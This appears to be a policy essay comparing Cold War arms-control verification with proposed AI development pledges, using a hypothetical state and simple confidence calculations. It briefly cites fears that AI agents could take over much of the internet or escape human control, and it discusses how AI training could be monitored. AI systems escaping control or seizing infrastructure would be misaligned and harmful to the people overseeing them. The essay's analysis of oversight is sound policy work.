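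In June Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others also refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a complete ban, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. The negotiators then left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. The final talks took ten days, after eight years of effort. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, it also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

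After the treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. But in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a participant in later negotiations recalls that underground testing continued "intensively". The US State Department, as quoted by Nuclear Museum, judged that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons", though it set an important precedent. The historian Richard Rhodes thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

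The first agreements on long-range missiles avoided inspections in a similar way. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and a treaty limiting missile defences. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to inspection had held up earlier agreements, so each side relied on its national technical means, such as satellites and intelligence-gathering. These were more effective because each country also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to detect.

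Analysts could count silos in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. SALT I therefore limited launchers but not warheads, and by the end of the decade each side had thousands more warheads than in 1972. Satellite images also showed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, where the missile-defence treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach until 1989. An AI agreement that covered only large buildings would probably have similar results. Rivals could watch the buildings without anyone's consent, and engineers would put more effort into better algorithms and smaller sites.

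### A limit signed sixteen years before its checks took effect

The closest precedent for Norland's cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, because it limited the size of an activity that both sides meant to continue. In March 1974 US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed in principle to ban nuclear explosions above a size they had yet to choose, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. By July their leaders had signed a treaty with a limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

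The treaty's protocol confined tests to named sites and, as FAS describes, listed technical data that the two sides would exchange only after ratification. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but in 1976 each announced separately that it would observe the limit.

The two governments then spent years arguing about measurement. American seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant tremors, using formulas based largely on tests in Nevada. The rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves more efficiently, so a permitted test of 100 kilotons could look like one of 200 or 300. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations and refused to ratify the treaty without better checks, while many seismologists thought the estimates were wrong. A similar dispute could arise over the size of a training run if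 a rival estimated it with a formula fitted to different chips.

In December 1987 the two governments agreed that each would measure an explosion at the other's test site. FAS dates the American part of this Joint Verification Experiment to 17 August 1988 and the Soviet part to 14 September. The visitors put a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the size of the explosion. The visitors could then compare this result with the tremor that distant seismographs recorded.

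According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the experiment's success made ratification possible. Negotiators agreed on new protocols in June 1990, and the treaty took effect on 11 December. Each side could now measure the other's test on site if its planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and inspect the site if it was above 35. But the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty took effect. The limit had therefore operated for fourteen years without agreed checks, and when they came, they mainly settled a dispute that may have been unfounded, since they were too late to be used on any Soviet test.

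The treaty banning all nuclear tests followed a different order. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and it still hasn't taken effect. Its monitoring system has matured anyway, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect.

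### From notices to inspections in Europe

Thirty-five states from both sides of the Cold War signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 and promised to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance. The promise had no legal force, and each state could choose whether to invite observers. In 1981, during a political crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a large exercise nearby without saying how many troops would take part. The other states could protest but had no right to inspect the exercise.

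They gained that right in the Stockholm Document of 1986. A state with doubts could name an area and send up to four inspectors. The host could not refuse and had to admit them within 36 hours, though it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers used the right in August 1987 to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data about each state's forces and visits to check that data.

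| Document | Size that requires notice | Notice period | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Observers if the host invites them |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Observers at 17,000 troops; short-notice inspections |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Observers at 13,000 troops; inspections and visits to check data |

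The notice period for military exercises doubled, and the troop threshold fell by almost two-thirds. The thresholds also gave states a reason to stay just below them. For a large exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, slightly under the number that would have required them to invite observers. Several Western governments believed that the true figure was far higher and that Russia had divided one exercise into several. Norland's companies could similarly report one training run as several.

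In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops near its border. Russia didn't reply within the 48 hours allowed, and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure couldn't prevent the invasion, but Russia's failure to reply was another warning of it. A War on the Rocks article on confidence-building measures argues that such departures from expected behaviour can be useful evidence, even though the measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces.

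Communication channels also developed slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and added permanent centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks in 1987. The United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013, and President Barack Obama used the hotline in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

### Limits and inspections together

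The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union combined a ban, declarations and inspections from the start. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, and inspectors began checking the declarations against the missiles within weeks of the treaty taking effect in June 1988. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

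American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant at Magna, Utah. In March 1990, during a dispute over a new X-ray machine at the Votkinsk gate, Soviet officials sent missiles out before the Americans could scan them. The two governments then agreed on procedures, and the monitoring continued. Because the inspectors were there every day, they could report the problem at once, and diplomats could deal with it before it wrecked the treaty.

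The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. By the time of the accusation, no party could request even a routine inspection, though inspectors might not have found the missile anyway, since the treaty had let them visit only declared sites.

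START, signed in 1991, applied the same approach to long-range missiles and bombers. According to a treaty history hosted by FAS, it was a great improvement on SALT II, which the United States never ratified. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Unlike the satellites used in 1972, inspectors could ask to see the front of a missile and count the objects on it, while covers hid the warheads' design.

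New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, but said it would still respect the limits. The treaty had begun with strong verification, but for its last three years it operated much like the threshold treaty before 1990. American officials could no longer certify the Russian warhead count, though they judged that any excess was small. New START expired on 5 February 2026 (*Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, Eurasia Review, 2026).

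### Stronger checks after Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set a deadline for arranging inspections after states had made their pledges. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections under agreements still to be negotiated. For the original members, talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty taking effect, and the agreements had to be in force within 18 months of the start of talks. Many states were late, but the treaty made failure to arrange inspections a breach in itself, which the Biological Weapons Convention did not.

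The IAEA did not have a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency gave states access to civilian nuclear technology as well as imposing obligations on them. Wasil and colleagues found that both the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate encourage participation by sharing peaceful benefits. These benefits gave governments a reason to accept inspectors, which a prohibition alone would not have done.

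The new inspections concentrated on nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991 only because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had given them exceptional powers. In June of that year, they photographed trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

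The Additional Protocol that followed in 1997 lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. It also requires states to declare research and manufacturing connected with nuclear fuel. It is in force in more than 140 states. But each state decides whether to join, so those with the most to hide can stay out. Iran applied the protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021, after the United States left the deal.

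Exposing a false declaration doesn't always make a state comply. In 1992 the IAEA found from samples that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium was wrong. When the agency demanded a special inspection the following year, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States may also leave stronger inspection powers unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, but Baker and colleagues note that nobody has ever carried one out.

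### What the United States and China have checked

The United States and China have no comparable history of inspecting each other's weapons. Shih and colleagues instead begin with lessons from the two countries' wider cooperation, and consider both its limits and its possibilities.

Some of that cooperation did involve checking. From about 1980 the two countries ran listening posts in western China that tracked Soviet missile tests, though this meant watching a third country. In the 1990s their nuclear laboratories worked together on ways to account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they gave a joint demonstration in Beijing. The programme ended soon afterwards amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. Any joint work on verification devices for AI would have to survive similar suspicions.

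Under an understanding reached in 2004, American officials also visit Chinese companies that have bought sensitive American goods, to confirm that the goods are where they should be. Chinese officials accompany them, and China was often slow to arrange the visits. In October 2022 the United States warned that it might cut off companies whose government prevented a check, and within months about two dozen Chinese companies had passed checks and come off a watch list.

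A similar threat led China to let American regulators inspect its auditors' records. For more than a decade, Beijing had kept them from inspecting the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. A 2020 US law would eventually have forced those companies off American exchanges if inspections remained blocked. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks examining audit records in Hong Kong. They could look at some sensitive material but not take it away, which is a form of managed access.

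In both cases, Chinese companies wanted something the United States could withhold, and the access was narrow and went only one way. American companies would probably object to Chinese officials reading their training records. The precedents therefore suggest that China can accept foreign inspectors, but they are much weaker evidence about reciprocal inspections of strategic technology.

China has accepted reciprocal checks elsewhere. In 1996 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to exchange information about forces near their borders and limit exercises there. The following year the five governments agreed on troop ceilings, with inspections.

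Political promises between the United States and China have a weaker record. In 2015 each promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge its "intent". Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions after the promise, but the decline had begun about a year earlier, so the promise may not have caused it.

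Disputes over other subjects have also interrupted official channels. China suspended several dialogues in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried the emergency telephone link and the Chinese military did not connect the call. IAPS still wants to adapt that link and existing military talks for incidents involving AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications.

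Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported in October that US and Chinese officials had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea the Chinese side raised. China still refused to discuss limits on its arsenal. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no concrete agreement. If the visits take place, China will have accepted a form of inspection before any limit, the reverse of the order the Soviet Union wanted in 1946.

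### Did the early steps cause the later ones?

The dates only partly support the idea that each modest step in this history led to a more demanding one.

| Promise | Signed | First right to inspect on site | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1972, under the new model agreement | 4 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | None | 54 years so far |
| SALT I limits on long-range missiles | 1972 | 1994, under START | 22 years |
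| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| Helsinki notices of exercises | 1975 | 1987, under the Stockholm Document | 11 years |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | 1988 | 6 months |

Between 1986 and 1991, Moscow agreed to four of these inspection arrangements, at Stockholm and in the INF Treaty, the new test protocols and START. Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted better relations and lower military spending. That is a more likely explanation for the timing than the passage of time or a steady build-up of trust, because the promises behind the inspections were made at very different times.

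The 1963 treaty also followed a political change. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Kennedy and Khrushchev began exchanging private letters about a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis. But the agreements of the early 1970s didn't prevent relations from becoming hostile in the early 1980s, and most of the remaining American and Russian arrangements collapsed between 2020 and 2026.

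Histories of successful treaties also leave out early steps that failed. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on its own for 18 months from August 1985, but the United States kept testing. Talks on reducing armies in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without producing an agreement.

Still, some early steps had effects that a change of leader doesn't explain. The joint experiment gave both sides measurements they could not have obtained from a distance. START's negotiators could draw on the working example of American inspectors at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty, and the inspectors stayed there under START after their INF work ended. In 1986, before either government allowed official monitoring, American scientists from a private environmental group worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismographs near the Soviet test site, and showed that foreign instruments could operate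 there without disaster.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the stronger claim that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. Better methods surely helped, but inspectors relied heavily on cameras, scales and tape measures, which had existed for decades, whereas the Soviets were newly willing to let inspectors in.

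The cases best support the view that early steps seldom improve relations by themselves but save time once relations improve. The threshold treaty was already signed and both leaders favoured it, yet it took three years to get from the agreement on a joint experiment to entry into force. Gorbachev was in power for less than seven years, and the governments might have missed the chance if they had started without an agreed limit, test data or experts who knew one another. For AI, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly when they have the political will.

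### Where AI differs

The threshold treaty's 150-kiloton limit was as strict in 1990, when its checks took effect, as in 1974, when it was signed. A cap on training computation would weaken as algorithms improved. If they keep improving threefold a year, developers would need only a twenty-seventh of the computing to reach a given capability after three years, which is how long it took to get from the agreement on the joint experiment to the treaty's entry into force. After 16 years, almost any cap would be pointless. Governments that sign an AI limit first and postpone verification would therefore have much less time to work out the checks than the signatories of 1974 had, and they would need to revise the limit in the meantime.

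States can also observe less of AI development from outside than they could of nuclear tests and missile silos. The pledges of 1963 and 1972 worked without inspectors because aircraft could collect fallout and satellites could photograph silos. Satellites can photograph a large data centre too, but Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn from outside what computations another state performs. They judge that rules about computing in data centres aren't verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. A pledge limited to what rivals can already see would cover buildings and power supplies but leave out most of what happens inside.

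Civilian use was already a problem for nuclear agreements. The threshold treaty left out explosions for purposes such as digging canals, because a peaceful nuclear explosive is much like a weapon. A separate 1976 treaty covered them and allowed observers at some explosions, years before Moscow accepted observers at weapons tests. Only closer checks could keep states from testing weapons under a civilian label. Frontier AI is mainly a commercial technology, so an agreement would face this problem at almost every site, along with the objections that companies raised to the biological weapons protocol.

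AI differs most sharply from nuclear weapons in the advantage a country might gain by being ahead. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality, since each side could destroy the other and neither expected to escape that danger. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that a large enough lead in AI might become permanent and decisive. A country that expected to gain such a lead would have little reason to notify its rival of its training runs, even if the notices were easy to verify. The talks of 1946 failed under similar conditions, when one country had a nuclear monopoly and the other was working to end it.

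China currently says the United States and Russia must first cut their much larger nuclear arsenals. Kimmel thinks China is racing for parity because it doesn't want to negotiate from behind, and he considers this a better guide to its behaviour in AI than the Cold War treaties are. But nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last. Daley thinks that if neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, both could gain from exchanging warnings of large training runs, even while they keep competing and accept no cap.

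## Should a pledge depend on verification?

Suppose Norland's rival offers to observe the same cap as Norland, 10²⁶ FLOP per model for two years. Norland's defence minister wants inspectors in the rival's data centres before Norland gives anything up. Her case has three premises:

1. If Norland holds back and the rival cheats, Norland ends up worse off than if neither had promised anything.
2. Without checks, Norland won't notice the cheating.
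3. Both governments know this, so they will either break an unchecked pledge or never make it.

If all three are true, Norland should wait for the inspectors. But each of them fits some promises much better than others.

### Restraint that pays whatever the rival does

AI companies also fear holding back alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes American laboratories that increasingly see a need to slow down, though doing so alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if they all held back. The problem also arises between states. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone,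 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

A country can benefit from some kinds of restraint whatever its rival does. Norland gains from guarding its models' weights against thieves even if the rival leaves its own unguarded. Governments also restrain their own companies for security reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Neither step depended on a Chinese promise. But both limited who could use finished models, which is probably a much smaller sacrifice for a country than not training stronger ones.

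A full pause could also be in a state's own interest, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In its model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. If that catastrophe were ten times as bad as winning is good, the expected loss from it would be 1.5 times the value of winning. The model has four possible outcomes, depending mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains and how far apart the two states are.

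| Outcome | What the states do | Would proof that the rival is pausing change their choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | No, since both pause anyway |
| Trust | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race | Yes |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it | No, since the laggard is exploiting the pause |
| Preemption | Both race | Not without a penalty for racing |

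The defence minister's argument is strongest in the Trust case, where doubt about the rival is the only obstacle. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a stable pause. Their 15% figure is an assumption based on surveys of researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Acting alone can also increase risk. In Gan's model, two domestic safety rules lowered the leading country's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raised the world's risk when the follower kept racing. The rules delayed the leader at a late stage, so the follower could catch up when AI was already very capable. The follower takes 12 months to catch up in the model, twice MIRI's estimate, because about 81% of its early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, which stop during a pause. However, Gan took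 the 12 months from a published scenario and fitted the 81% to it, so the longer estimate isn't independent evidence.

### Breaches that come to light anyway

A company can't release a model to the public in secret, so if Norland's rival promised to release no model before a certain date, anyone with an internet connection could see if it broke the promise. Other breaches come to light through accidents or defectors. The Soviet biological weapons programme was exposed this way, but only after years.

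Discovering a violation years later would be too late for some of the dangers that motivate AI pledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet. Norland could do little if it learned two years afterwards that its rival had secretly trained such a system.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises this point against Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on self-improving AI. Amodei takes the SALT agreements as his model, but satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited. The newspaper objects that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The objection is fair for satellites. With the rival's consent, a meter on the power cables could usually distinguish the two,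 but it couldn't measure how fast the models were improving, which METR struggled to do even inside Anthropic.

The minister is therefore right to expect secrecy about training inside a guarded building, but she should not demand inspectors for a promise about public releases, which outsiders can already see.

### What an unchecked pledge can lead to

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the minister's third premise with a model in which two states race to deploy advanced AI even though each expects to lose by it. Suppose Norland and its rival would each lose 2 units by going first and 5 by going second. Both would rather go first. On this account, a voluntary pause is unlikely to work because a promise to pause doesn't change those losses.

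*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if penalties make breaking an agreement worse for a state than keeping it, cautious states gain an advantage over reckless ones. Verification would then help by giving each side reason to believe the other is complying. This supports including verification in the finished agreement, but a government might still have good reason to make its pledge before verification exists.

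An early promise can help bring about the checks it lacks, because it gives officials a reason to meet and a finance ministry something specific to fund. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, nobody could check whether he would. Altman soon matched the promise, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord then recommended similar steps to other companies, and that Anthropic has "begun working with embedded evaluators", which could mean anything from first meetings to daily access.

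Amodei's promise may not have caused everything that followed. The break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed the public, and the companies were under pressure to act. Some promises make later checks harder to get, as happened with biological weapons. An unchecked pledge seems more likely to lead to verification if it sets a date for the next step and includes money to prepare for it.

### How much confidence is enough

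The minister's argument treats verification as something Norland either has or lacks, but a check can also be good enough for one promise and too weak for another. Suppose mutual restraint is worth *B* to Norland, compared with a race, and holding back while the rival cheats costs it *S*. If Norland thinks the rival will comply with probability *p*, it expects to gain *pB* − (1 − *p*)*S* by holding back. This is positive only if

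*p* > *S* ÷ (*B* + *S*).

With *B* = 1 and *S* = 3, Norland has to be more than 75% confident. Suppose its intelligence service puts the chance of compliance at 60%. Norland then runs a check that catches 90% of breaches and gives a false alarm for 5% of honest rivals. If the check finds nothing, Norland's confidence rises to

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%.

If the check caught only 30% of breaches, finding nothing would raise Norland's confidence to 67%, and Norland should still refuse. The next table varies the loss from being cheated and keeps *B* at 1.

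| Cost of being cheated (*S*) | Confidence needed | No check (60%) | Weak check finds nothing (67%) | Strong check finds nothing (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 1.8 | 64% | Too low | Enough | Enough |
| 3 | 75% | Too low | Too low | Enough |
| 20 | 95% | Too low | Too low | Too low |

When being cheated costs only 0.5, Norland can hold back without any check. When it costs 20, even the strong check isn't enough.

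To reach 75% confidence, Norland needs a check that catches only about 53% of breaches. It could also run the weak check three times. If all three found nothing, its confidence would rise to 79%, provided each had an independent chance of catching a breach. But an honest rival would then have a 14% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, and a trick that defeated the check once might well defeat it every time.

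A strong check is also useful when officials disagree. An adviser who thought the rival only 30% likely to comply would raise that estimate to 80% if the strong check found nothing, which is enough for the cap. If the weak check found nothing, the estimate would rise to only about 37%.

All of these inputs are estimates. Tests of power meters have produced detection rates above 90%, but only for declared sites and mostly in simulation. Nobody can measure *S* for a race that hasn't happened, and officials who oppose an agreement will tend to estimate it high. The formula is still useful because they have to state which number they dispute.

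### Timing, punishment and repeated dealings

The formula assumes that Norland decides once and then bears the full cost if the rival cheats. In practice Norland could resume its own training as soon as it discovered a breach. Suppose being cheated costs 3 units if Norland never finds out but only 0.5 if it finds out early. With a 90% chance of early discovery, the expected cost falls to

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75,

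and the confidence Norland needs falls from 75% to 43%. Leaving false alarms aside, it could start holding back at 60%, before the check had produced a single result, as long as the check was already running. With a 30% chance of early discovery, it would need 69%.

The same pledge needs better checks between close rivals than between distant ones, because cheating has to be caught sooner. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

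The formula also treats the rival's honesty as fixed, but the prospect of punishment could change it. A rival that expects Norland to catch it and respond has less reason to cheat, so a good check can raise the 60% before anyone uses it. This works only if the rival believes Norland would respond. Gan finds that a government will restart development after discovering a breach only if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. If Norland had paused because it thought stronger models might escape human control, its rival could reasonably doubt that it would rush to build one.

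Repeated dealings can replace some verification. Suppose a rival would gain 4 units once by cheating, while the agreement is worth 1 unit a year to it. If cheating would end the agreement, the rival would lose by cheating whenever it expected the agreement to otherwise last more than four years. This deterrent fails if one successful breach would give a lasting lead, because the cheat would no longer care about later rounds. It also works only if someone notices the breach, so repeated dealings seldom remove the need for verification.

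### Four views on what should come first

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University (2026) wants rivals to start with verification, rather than follow the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Dong proposes tools that make trust less necessary, such as repeatable tests run by third parties and records of a model's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed. Dong expects even a sincere safety pledge to offer Washington "scant reassurance" if it is unverified. Beijing, meanwhile, objects that American institutions write most of the standards used to judge whether American companies' models are safe. Dong therefore wants the two countries to design the tests together, with scientists from Europe, Singapore and elsewhere.

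The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in late July 2026, also starts with tools. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. Its signatories, at first 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies and later more than 1,300, believe that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They think no single company or country can slow down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. But they don't call for a pause, and Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they aren't asking anyone to change speed now. As employees who don't set their companies' plans, they are not in a position to promise such a change themselves.

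The American and Chinese governments have in practice put pledges before verification. Their September statements promised talks and human control of AI, but neither government said how anyone would check compliance. Officials have not defended this order as a theory. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September dialogue, comes closest to a defence. It suggests that agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and sharing research could create room for keeping AI under human control. In the formula's terms, the September promises needed little confidence because they required neither side to give up anything important.

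Scher and colleagues at MIRI want their treaty's limits and verification to start together. They call verification a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other, but they would not wait for ideal equipment. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors to put inside them. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching the full agreement in stages, and warn that delay could make monitoring harder as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

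The Institute for Progress favours a milder version, in which the US government would use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the recommendations, doubt the case for slowing down but support verification technology because they want policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never materialise. Another reason to develop the technology early, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that verification can make coordination possible even between countries that deeply distrust each other.

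Amodei would act alone where he thinks that is safe. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He calls the evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, so his first unilateral offer is a form of verification. He is more cautious about the other two steps. He says some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, and any deal with authoritarian states would have to account for "the challenges of verifying compliance". He adds that the steps don't have to be taken strictly in order.

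These views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different promises. Anthropic gives up some secrecy by letting in an evaluator, whereas MIRI's treaty would end the race for superintelligence.

### Opponents whom no inspector could satisfy

Some people would oppose a slowdown even if everyone could verify it. They think *B* in the formula is zero or negative, in which case no level of confidence makes restraint worthwhile.

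Amodei takes this view of a complete pause, though not of slower progress. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A verified pause that included China would address only the concern about authoritarian states. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. His answer would show whether better verification could change his mind.

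Others, including the participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, discuss the cancer cures the world would lose during an eighteen-month pause, and whether product liability already makes companies careful enough. Someone who thinks it does has little reason to want a treaty. One participant, Nathan Lambert, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, but still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause. Elon Musk expects research to continue regardless and suggests that companies withhold new capabilities from the public. Outsiders could see such a delay, but the companies could still use the models themselves.

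President Trump's position is harder to classify. He opposes slowing down, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Taken literally, these remarks describe a winner-takes-all race, which makes *S* enormous and leaves the least room for a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. But a mutual slowdown could in principle preserve the American lead, and the remarks don't address that possibility. Very strong verification might matter to Trump if the lead is his only concern, but it won't if he thinks the risks are imaginary.

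China's state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei gives his critics some grounds, since he wants to keep export controls on chips while the two countries negotiate. An inspector could confirm that both sides had obeyed a cap, but not that the cap was fair. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask for relief from export controls before discussing inspections.

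### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The AI publication Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

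The change fits the confidence model fairly well. A company far ahead of its competitors loses little if it stops for a few months and they don't, so it needs little confidence that they will stop too. A company level with its competitors could lose its position by stopping alone, and the world might be no safer, because someone else would soon train an equally dangerous model.

But the condition, as reported, depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on what its competitors do. A competitor could prove that it had paused, and Anthropic's promise would still not apply if the two were level. The promise therefore gives competitors no reason to hold back. If every leading company adopted the same condition, none of them would have to pause in a close race, which is when Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

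Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken the new promise. They would need to know how its best unreleased model compared with its competitors', and how large a lead counts as significant. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the AI race. If he is right, the promise might already apply, but "winning" could mean a lead of six months or six days. The new promise leaves the company to make a judgement about competitors in addition to the judgement about safeguards that the old one already left to it.

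A pledge could instead depend on what competitors do. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop training above a stated size if two named competitors accepted the same limit and let evaluators verify their compliance. Each company would then have something to gain by joining. Competition law may prevent such an agreement, which is one reason Amodei wants government support for coordination.

In November Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". He did not mention competitors, so this promise goes further than the February policy as reported. But it depends entirely on what the company believes, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Evaluators can't check such a promise until someone writes down which test results would change the company's mind.

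### False assurance

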